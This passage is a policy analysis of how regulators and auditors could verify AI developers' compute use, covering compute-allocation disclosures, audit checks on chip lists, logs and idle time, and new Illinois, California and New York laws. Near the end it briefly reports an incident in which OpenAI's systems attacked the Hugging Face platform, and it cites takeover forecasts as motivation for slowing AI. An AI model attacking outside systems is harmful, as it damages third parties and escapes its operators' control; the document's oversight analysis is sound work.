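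*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026 to discuss evidence about AI systems that doesn't require unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. No complete system exists yet, so no red team has tested one by trying to cheat or steal secrets.

### Assurance and secrecy

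Daley doubts that better technology will resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy, because each gain in assurance may expose more secrets. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a threshold. Each side restricts its data for fear of spying. The missing data leaves doubt about compliance, which opponents use to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying. Better analysis makes cheating easier to detect but also lets the other side infer more from the same data.

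The history of nuclear testing supports part of this argument. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Sealed records can give a verifier more assurance without handing it more secrets. A verifier that runs 3,000 checks instead of 300 can detect a share of false records one-tenth as large with the same confidence, and it still receives only the agreed answer. However, more of the operator's data passes through the verifier's machine, so secrecy depends less on what the report contains and more on how well the machine's room is sealed. Daley calls the aim of separating the evidence from the secret "filterability", and accepts that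 a zero-knowledge proof can limit what its own transcript reveals. But Daley considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do this against a hostile state, and the tests so far give no reason to disagree.

Supporters of verification also argue that technology can change the politics. Harack and colleagues say that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it, so investing in verification now could make more agreements possible later. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a method has to exist before negotiations begin. Daley partly agrees and recommends joint tests before governments settle their positions. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test ban's verification system, a pace far too slow for AI.

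The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes the more basic objection that arms control is the wrong model, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. Arms control was designed to count and cap weapons. Sealed records don't answer this objection, since they can show whether a company or state kept to a limit but not whether the limit was worth having.

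Both criticisms are weaker for a national regulator. It can fine a company that refuses a check, and the company mainly fears leaks to competitors, not an enemy government planning for war. A legislature can also set the standard of proof in law instead of negotiating it with the company being inspected. The legislature would still have to decide how large an undeclared run the checks must be able to find. That choice of f is political, but once it is made, anyone can work out n from the formula.

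## Auditing a report of how a company divides its compute

Most of the checks so far concern how much computation went into one model or ran on one cluster. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies report how they divide all their compute between improving their models, serving customers and other work. Outside auditors would check the reported division.

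*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls such a report a VCAD. Lifland wants companies to start "pacing" as soon as possible, which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. He argues that almost any slowdown needs these reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as requiring a company to wait before using a new model in its own research. He also argues that if only the big training runs were delayed, better training methods would accumulate unused, and progress could jump when the runs resumed.

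A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) turned the idea into a procedure. Larsen and Dean's post of the same title on the AI Futures Project's blog (2026) roughly estimates that if companies limited research on stronger AI to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027, this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up more lasting rules. They also say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". The procedure may be useful even to readers who doubt the forecast, since a regulator with more ordinary aims might also want to know how a company divides its compute.

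### From job log to published shares

The procedure has four steps, starting with a log. Each company would keep a database covering every chip-hour it uses. Each entry would give the user, the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Code and datasets; the jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it, if any |
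| Serving customers | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the work feeds into training |
| The company's own use of its models | The same, plus any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring for misuse or other problems | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the work it monitored |

The log would omit model weights, as well as transcripts where the company has promised not to keep the data. It would record links between jobs because AI agents can now start research jobs themselves, and an auditor may need to trace a chain of jobs back to a person.

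In the second step, the company sorts and adds up the entries. It converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and the conversion ratio can change the result a lot. Suppose a company uses 25,000 new chips for research and 25,000 old ones for customers. Research takes half the chip-hours, but if one new chip counts as two old ones, it takes two-thirds of the compute. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs improved the company's AI, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.

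The third step is to publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the shares, explain how the company and its auditor arrived at them, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving its AI. The company would choose these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

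Dean and Larsen would start by putting the report in the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law. They want to move it as soon as possible into a document where a false statement has real consequences, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers internally before signing them. That is plausible, since executives already check financial accounts this way.

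In the fourth step an outside auditor verifies the report.

### One example disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures for a company before and after it moves compute away from research on stronger AI:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
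| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1 percent in the last column is the remainder after the other five shares. Customer work that feeds into training counts towards the company's capabilities total, so the total falls from 66 to 20 percent.

The report has no separate line for the company's own use of its models, because that use is classified by its purpose. Generating answers for reinforcement learning therefore counts as capabilities R&D when it helps build a stronger model, even though a workload classifier would label it as inference. But this makes the most important number in the report depend on someone's judgement of what jobs were for.

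### Capabilities research and other research

Dean and Larsen deliberately define capabilities work broadly. A job counts if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes the model safer. The category covers experimenting with algorithms and data, preparing data, training stronger models, and using existing models to help with any of these. They admit that the definition is imprecise and has many edge cases, but they think this matters little as long as a company can't use its "non-capabilities" compute to make its AI much stronger.

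That condition is hard to check. A method for catching a model's mistakes makes it more trustworthy, but those mistakes can also become training data for a better model. Teaching a model to follow instructions closely makes it safer and easier to sell. The researchers may not know which effect will be larger until the experiment is over, and an auditor knows less than they do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) predicts that a regulator would find the distinction very difficult for these reasons, and that most research would probably be a mixture.

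That earlier proposal tried to avoid the problem by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. However, researchers might keep the company's best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggested starting at 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm if all of it went into capabilities.

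A broad definition of capabilities work could discourage safety research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) warns that ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes, but also that the rules shouldn't discourage companies from reducing risk. A company near a 15 percent cap on capabilities work would have a reason to drop a safety experiment that also improves capabilities, because the whole experiment would count against the cap. A narrow definition would remove that reason, but it would also make it easier for the company to label capabilities work as safety. Splitting mixed jobs in proportion to their effects would be fairer, but nobody can measure those effects well enough to audit the split.

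### Checking the chip list

The other parts of the report are easier to verify. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can check now or soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the basic method, compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

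Take a hypothetical company with 50,000 chips that reports the "before" shares for a period of 90 days. The most its chips could have supplied is

50,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 108 million chip-hours

Of these, it reports that 69.1 million went to capabilities R&D, 20.5 million to serving customers, 2.2 million to customer work that feeds into training, 4.3 million to safeguards, and 4.3 million to non-capabilities R&D, and that 7.6 million went unused.

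The auditor has to start with the chip list, because every share is a fraction of the total compute those chips could supply. Comparing the list with delivery records, leases and, on newer chips, signed proofs of identity catches chips that don't exist, chips of the wrong type, and wrong dates. Dates matter because a chip that arrived on day 60 of a 90-day period can supply only 30 days of work. The random check of 300 boards described earlier could show that no more than about 1 percent of the list is wrong.

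To find chips missing from the list, the auditor also needs to search the buildings and check the company's accounts for hardware purchases and rented computing. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. They had treaties between governments in mind, and a company is less able than a government to control who enters its buildings and what they find.

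### Reconciling logs, counters and bills

The job logs should add up to about 100.4 million chip-hours, which is the total minus the idle time. The auditor can find jobs that appear twice or not at all by adding up the hours, as long as they also build a timeline for each chip and check that no hour is assigned to two jobs. They can then compare the logs with the chips' activity counters to find chips that worked while listed as idle, and long jobs that barely used their chips.

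The company's own software reads those counters, so the auditor should compare them with something the company controls less, such as the electricity supplier's meter. At about 1 kilowatt per busy chip, the logged jobs would use roughly 100 gigawatt-hours. If all the idle chips had been working too, the meter would show up to 7.6 gigawatt-hours more. An auditor could notice a difference of that size, but would probably miss one of 1 gigawatt-hour because power draw varies between jobs. Baker and colleagues also describe checking whether declared uses add up to the total estimated from power sensors. The open problems they list include predicting the best utilisation a job could reach, and the power it should draw, from a description of the job and the cluster.

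Customer work has another independent record, because the company bills customers for tokens. If the log attributes 20.5 million chip-hours to customers, the number of tokens should be consistent with the invoices and with how many tokens each kind of chip can process per hour. This check catches work that the log attributes to customers but that no customer received. It works less well for free users, who aren't billed, and matters most for customers whose transcripts the company doesn't keep, because the auditor can't read what the model did for them.

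An auditor also has to know that the model named in an entry is the one that ran. The company could fingerprint each model's weights, as in the sealed records described earlier, and the software that loads the model could log the fingerprint. The auditor would then compare the logged fingerprint with the named model's fingerprint, without seeing the weights. Unless that software is trusted, though, the logged fingerprint would be another self-report.

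### Accounting for idle time

Dean and Larsen count as idle any hardware that is switched off or unused, including hot spares (working machines kept ready to replace broken ones), downtime, and new racks that haven't started work. The company in the example might explain its 7.56 million idle chip-hours like this:

| Explanation | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 hot spares for the whole period | 2.70 million | Chip identities and low power readings |
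| Repairs and restarts | 3.24 million | Fault codes, repair tickets, orders for parts |
| 1,000 new chips waiting 30 days to start | 0.72 million | Delivery and start-up dates |
| None | 0.90 million | None |

Repair records are useful because several departments and suppliers create them for their own reasons. A claim that 500 machines were broken for a month should come with fault codes from before the repair, parts orders and records of technicians' hours. Checking these records catches invented idle time and honest mistakes, such as counting a repaired machine as broken for an extra week.

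The 0.9 million unexplained chip-hours could have supplied about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, an eighth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By Scher and Thiergart's test, that is too few hours for a training run of that size, provided the other 107.1 million were used as declared. The gap may only be a logging fault, but it is a reason to ask for more records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of what can happen when governments escalate on ambiguous technical signs.

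### Sampling jobs and interviewing staff

A job can appear correctly in every log and still carry the wrong label. To catch this, the auditor has to read the code, look at the datasets and ask what the job was for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests starting with the jobs that use the most compute and checking whether they are capabilities research. The auditor would then sample the remaining jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours.

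The auditor can save work by sampling only from the categories that a company would overstate to look cautious. Such a company would not overstate capabilities R&D, so in the "before" example the auditor can sample only from customer service, safeguards and non-capabilities R&D, which make up 27 percent of the hours. If mislabeled jobs in those categories used 1 percent of the cluster's total hours, they would account for one in every 27 hours sampled from, and by the formula in the previous section, about 80 draws would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

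In the "after" example, the same three labels cover 73 percent of the hours, and the auditor would need about 220 draws. So the more the company claims to be pacing, the more draws the audit needs. Both numbers are right only if the auditor recognises every wrong label drawn. That's doubtful for mixed research, and an auditor who recognised only half of the wrong labels would need roughly twice as many draws. Workload classifiers can flag jobs that look like training, within the limits described earlier, but they can't separate safety from capabilities research, because both involve training models.

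Interviews can help an auditor learn what a job was for and find compute that the records omit. The auditor can question the engineers who ran a sampled job separately, then compare their explanations with each other and with the log. The auditor can also ask operations staff, who know where the machines are, whether the company uses any that aren't on the list. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, and both have precedents. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are, and how well they lie. The AI Futures Project thought that if the government imposed harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection alone might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. This is more plausible when a project has hundreds of staff than when it has five.

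None of these checks requires the model weights, but they expose code, datasets and research plans, which would also be useful to a competitor. The AI Futures Project proposed in August that auditors have the same access as privileged employees. That access would make the audit convincing, but it would also make each auditor a possible source of leaks. Keeping the sampled jobs on the company's premises, as with sealed records, would reduce this risk.

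### Two ways a report can be false

Lifland separates two things an auditor has to establish: that the company has accurately described the compute the auditor knows about, and that it hasn't left any out. Reconciliation, idle-time records and job samples mainly help check the description. Omissions are harder to detect because the 108 million chip-hours come from the chip list, so the account can balance perfectly even if some of the company's compute was never listed.

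Financial records may help auditors find compute that a company rents elsewhere. Renting 3,000 chips for 90 days would supply about 6.5 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $13 million. The payment should appear in the accounts, though it is easy to overlook in a company that spends billions.

Dean and Larsen are most worried about compute outside the company and about misclassified capabilities work, and they think both could happen without anybody explicitly lying. They recommend that companies specifically claim in each report that they did neither. An executive who signed such a claim could no longer excuse an omission by saying that the form didn't require the information. They also accept that some risks would remain, including deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

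### What an error could hide

If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an H100, and reaches 40 percent of it, the whole cluster performs about

108 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in the 90 days. A small percentage of that is still a lot of computation:

| Error | Chip-hours | FLOP | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.08 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 chips for 90 days |
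| 6% | 6.48 million | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,000 chips for 90 days |

An error of 6 percent could therefore hide almost enough computation to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Over four such periods it could hide 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The hidden computation would also count as large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips for several months. For a larger company, with a million chips of this kind, 6 percent over 90 days would be 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

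The 6 percent figure is Dean and Larsen's own forecast for a system they are still asking companies to build. They argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for ways around it, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under "significant adversarial pressure". Measuring the error rate would require trials in which auditors look for false entries and someone else knows how many there are.

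In the hypothetical audit, the chip list could be wrong by up to 1 percent, another 0.8 percent of the hours had no explanation, and the job samples could miss misdescribed work worth about 1 percent. These add up to a little under 3 percent. The remaining 3 points, roughly, would have to cover mixed research and any compute left off the list.

The only figure available for mixed research is an assumption. In its August modelling, the AI Futures Project assumed that using 25 percent of a company's compute for safety research would advance its AI as much as using another 5 percent for capabilities. At that ratio, the 11 percent for non-capabilities R&D in the "after" example would be equivalent to 2.2 points of capabilities work. That just fits, but a company that used a quarter of its compute for safety research would use up nearly the whole 6 percent. There is no similar assumption for compute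 left off the list.

Records kept in good faith can also have gaps of more than 6 percent, as the MIT cluster's readings and Meta's chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B did. Neither Meta nor MIT designed its records for an audit, so a company that did could have much smaller gaps. But keeping gaps to 6 percent would be a considerable achievement, and it's too early to expect it.

Whether an error of 6 percentage points is acceptable depends on what the regulator needs to check. If a company says it has cut capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent of its compute, an error of that size still leaves a large cut. But if the law caps capabilities work at 15 percent and the company reports exactly 15, the true figure could be 21, which is 40 percent over the cap. A regulator could lower the cap to allow for the error, but that would penalise honest companies.

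An auditor's report should say which conclusions the evidence supports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels to standardise what auditors can and cannot conclude from different audits. For a compute disclosure, one level might mean that the auditor had checked the company's arithmetic, and a higher level that the auditor had counted the chips, read the sampled jobs and looked for compute elsewhere. The paper also recommends examining the company as a whole, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

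### Are shares too coarse?

Even perfectly accurate shares leave out much of what a regulator would want to know, most obviously the company's total compute. A company that cut capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent of its compute while its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold would be doing as much of that work as before. Dean and Larsen's list of contents for the report doesn't explicitly include the total, so a regulator who wanted to know whether research was slowing would have to ask for it.

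Like thresholds, shares don't capture gains from better algorithms. The category "capabilities R&D" also covers both thousands of small experiments and one huge training run, which may call for very different responses. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, agree with Governor Newsom's objection to compute thresholds and want regulators to look instead at how people use a system and whether its training data suits that use. They wrote before the VCAD proposal, but their point also applies to shares. A company could report that 51 percent of its compute goes to serving customers without revealing whether those customers are writing advertisements or planning cyberattacks.

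The AI Futures Project had acknowledged a related weakness in August. Capping research at a constant percentage of compute would gain most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when the time is worth least. It preferred a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a limit. But such estimates are subjective, and companies would pressure the assessors. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, whereas a rule on compute shares would treat every company alike.

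The best argument for the coarse figures is that counting chip-hours takes less judgement than estimating danger, so a biased auditor has less room to distort the result. The 30 project descriptions in each report would add some detail. If 10 percent of the non-capabilities compute went to mislabelled projects, a random 30 would include at least one 96 percent of the time. Outside experts could then notice it, if the descriptions were honest. Lifland doesn't expect the shares to be sufficient either, and thinks measurements of what models can do are highly desirable for every pacing proposal.

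More detail would also reveal more to competitors. Regular totals can already expose a company's schedule, and totals for each project would also show what a new model was for. A sensible compromise would be for the company to publish the shares and confidentially give the regulator the total and a breakdown of the largest jobs.

### A more cautious case for transparency

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued for more openness in August 2026 but did not accept that AI development should slow down now. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development. It found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but no good evidence that this was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's measurements suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed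 no recent acceleration.

IFP would therefore set thresholds in advance for when automated research becomes dangerous. The government would encourage a company to move compute and staff to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI, only if the company crossed a threshold. IFP gives weight to the harm of acting too early, including slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. It also sees a risk in not preparing, because a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

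*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that companies publish much more about how AI is progressing and how far they have automated their own research. Most of this would be voluntary, but the law would require companies to manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish the principles that a model is trained to follow. Fist, Khan and colleagues consider the secrecy problem manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical measures, and because the public interest in company-specific information outweighs the commercial cost. They would still keep some breakthroughs out of public view.

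This is easier to accept for a yearly account of how much research a company has automated than for compute shares every two weeks, which reveal more about its plans. Voluntary disclosure has the opposite weakness, because the companies most likely to publish are those with favorable figures, and without an auditor nobody can tell whether the figures are true. But starting with voluntary reports would let companies and auditors learn which claims the logs can support before a legislature writes a percentage into law.

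IFP's proposals for testing would be useful to either side. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to lead a consortium with industry that would build hardware testbeds, run prize competitions and construct a fully verifiable data centre. A testbed like that could be used to check the 6 percent figure. One team would prepare compute reports containing known errors, and a separate team of auditors would look for them. The share of errors the auditors missed would show how far to trust a real report.

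## Who may act as an auditor and what the new laws require

Audits of compute reports need rules on who may conduct them and who sees the findings. Three American states have begun to set such rules for AI audits in general, though none requires an audit of compute. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, California will keep a public register of AI auditors, and New York requires no audit. An auditor in Illinois could still have reason to ask for compute records.

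### Four kinds of official recognition

People often confuse accreditation, certification, registration and government approval. They differ in who judges the auditor, and how thoroughly:

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A recognised body assesses whether a firm is competent and independent enough for one kind of audit, and keeps checking afterwards | Firms that verify emissions reports in the European Union |
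| Certification | An outside body confirms that a product, a person or a company's procedures meet a written standard | A data centre with a certificate for its information security |
| Registration | The auditor's name and details go on an official list | California's planned register |
| Government approval | Officials accept a particular firm for a particular task | The consultant at KAUST, by its own account |

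Certification usually applies to the company being examined, while accreditation applies to the firm that examines it, so a company can hold a certificate from an unaccredited firm. Registration is the weakest of the four because it may involve no test of skill. California's register will list any accreditations an auditor has, but an auditor won't need one to register, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

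### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the bill's audit requirement the first of its kind in the United States.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the duty on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operation count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work into stages, as it might have done under the federal draft of 2024.

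The developer chooses the auditor. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, but it needs no accreditation or state approval. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises, sign confidentiality agreements and take no notes or copies.

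The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report also lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information reviewed. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

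Those officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. It must explain each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The state still depends on the developer's judgement of what to leave out.

### Compute records in an Illinois audit

The annual audit covers only the section of the Act on safety frameworks and related reports. A safety framework is a document in which the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. That section does not require developers to count chips, chip-hours or FLOP. Compute is instead part of the definition of a frontier model, which determines whether the Act applies. If a developer wrongly calculated its total as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold, it would not be audited under the Act, so no auditor would correct the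 error.

For a developer above the threshold, an auditor could still need compute records for several reasons:

- The developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework promised new safety tests after every doubling of training compute, the auditor would have to check the compute to know whether the tests were due.
- The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company. Scheduler logs could show when that use began.
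- The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights. A log of which machines loaded a model could confirm or contradict the company's account.

Dean and Larsen's plan to put compute shares into published safety frameworks would therefore have more force in Illinois than in California. If a company committed in its Illinois framework to report those shares accurately, the annual audit would probably cover that commitment. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer implements its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But companies don't have to make the commitment, and the audit requirement gives them a reason to avoid it.

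### California's three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) preceded the Illinois Act and also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither the California law nor the New York law requires an independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and that they disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. The report also concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

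Governor Newsom approved two more laws in September 2026 that could help build a system of outside audits. One of them, AB 1405, covers the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must supply their business details, the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate.

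A covered audit is one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of this definition, described in the California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, covered only audits that a state statute required. It would have excluded audits of compliance with SB 53, which doesn't require audits. The final wording probably includes them, even when a company orders them voluntarily.

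The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require a copy for the state. The report must state the audit's limits, including "material gaps" in the evidence or access. This would be valuable in a compute audit because an auditor who had seen the job logs but not the purchase records would have to say so, and readers would know that the auditor hadn't looked for missing chips.

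SB 813 creates a more selective category, the independent verification organisation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and the metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency can consider suspending an organisation for conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. This is closer to accreditation than the register is, because officials assess the applicant's competence.

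But no developer has to hire such an organisation, and the law gives it no right to see anyone's records. Each organisation makes an annual report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, not on the companies it has assessed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI gives the act's threshold as 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Illinois. Developers must report safety incidents to the department, and the new office and the attorney general share enforcement against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

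The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies' records. It is unclear whether its new office could use its rulemaking power to ask for compute figures, or whether it would.

| Law | Who may audit | Auditor's access | Who gets the report | Compute records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent firm that the developer chooses | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer; officials and the public get redacted copies | Only if needed to check the framework |
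| California SB 53 | No audit required | None | No audit report | Only in the threshold |
| California AB 1405 | Any registered auditor | Whatever the company agrees to | The audited company | Only if within the agreed scope |
| California SB 813 | An organisation that the state has designated | Whatever the company agrees to | No rule for individual audits | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None | No audit report | Only in the threshold |

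### Federal bills and voluntary promises

A federal law could replace this patchwork, but MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled in September, even though Newsom and the big AI companies were calling for national standards. The federal bill closest to passing in early December, the Chip Security Act, covers exported chips and would not require audits of a developer's compute in the United States.

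Under the Illinois Act, the state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law that developers may follow instead. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. This is a useful test for the pending FRONTIER Act and other bills, since a bill that relied only on companies' own statements would fail. But a bill could pass without mentioning compute, and Congress could also override state laws outright.

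In the meantime, some companies have made promises about outside oversight. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law. The same month, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

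An embedded evaluator could be well placed to notice an undeclared training run, because people who share an office with engineers hear about their projects. How useful embedded evaluators are for checking compute depends on whether they can read the scheduler logs and purchase records, and on whom they may tell about discrepancies.

### The emissions comparison

Europe has checked a different physical quantity this way for two decades. The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations, factories and airlines to hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A company that under-reports saves money, much as a developer might save itself trouble by under-reporting compute. For a power station, the yearly cycle works like this:

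1. The operator writes a monitoring plan, which sets out its meters and calculations, and a national authority approves it.
2. The operator measures the fuel it burns and multiplies the amount by the fuel's energy content, the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, and the share that actually burns.
3. An accredited verifier checks the data and normally visits the site. It then states whether it is reasonably sure that the report contains no material error.
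4. The operator sends the verified report to the authority and later surrenders its allowances. If it surrenders too few, it owes a fine of at least €100 per tonne and still has to make up the shortfall.

National accreditation bodies assess the verifiers before they start, review them every year and can suspend them. Accreditation bodies from other countries check the national ones. The operator pays the verifier but doesn't control the public body that accredits it.

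The monitoring plan would carry over well. Before a run, a developer and a regulator could agree on which chips count, which number format sets their peak speed, and how to treat synthetic data and discarded experiments. These choices can change a compute estimate by more than measurement error does, and settling them early would stop a company from picking the most convenient answer afterwards.

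The definition of a material error would carry over too, but the emissions limits are much stricter than the error now accepted for compute estimates. Under EU emissions rules, an error is normally material above 5 percent of the total, or above 2 percent for sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. The European Commission accepts a 30 percent error in estimates of training compute. Yet even 2 percent of a large cluster's total is a lot of compute. For the company with 50,000 chips in the previous section, 2 percent would be 2.16 million chip-hours, or about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of the threshold in the AI Act.

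Other parts carry over badly:

| Feature of emissions checking | Position for compute |
|---|---|
| Fuel suppliers' invoices give an independent record of nearly all the carbon going in | Invoices show chips and electricity, not the work they did |
| Trusted, calibrated meters measure the fuel | The operator's own software reads the chip counters |
| A power station stays in one place | A developer can split a run among several data centres and countries |
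| A tonne counts the same whatever it was for | A regulator may need to know the purpose of each job |
| Authorities can publish each site's total | A regular total can reveal a company's plans |

The most serious difference between auditing carbon emissions and auditing compute is how much a verifier can learn from invoices. Carbon that enters a power station as fuel has to end up as gas, ash or unburnt stock, so a verifier can check fuel purchases against those amounts. Purchase records for chips look much the same whether an hour of chip time went unused or was used and concealed, and the other records that could distinguish the two are less exact than a fuel meter.

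The emissions system also started before the EU had common rules for accrediting verifiers. Member states used their own rules at first, and the common ones applied only from 2013. A compute scheme could likewise begin with government-approved auditors and add accreditation once there was a standard to assess them against.

### Independence when the company pays

All the laws that address payment allow the audited company to pay the auditor, and both the Illinois Act and SB 813 forbid a fee that depends on the findings. An auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again the next year. The Illinois Act increases this risk because the developer hires an auditor every year and can choose a different one each time.

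AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on other conflicts. An auditor may not examine a system or control that it designed, developed or operated for the client. That rule would matter in arrangements like KAUST's, where Alvarez & Marsal want the outside party involved from the design stage. A firm also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client on the subject of the audit.

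Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are still taking part in the audit. An engineer could therefore join the company right after finishing a compute audit, with detailed knowledge of what auditors check and what they miss.

An auditor can also depend on a company for things other than money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reproduces an article reporting that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models. METR also used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings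 were wrong, but an investigator who needs the company's tools can't easily continue if the company withdraws them. A compute auditor who relies on the operator's monitoring software is in a similar position.

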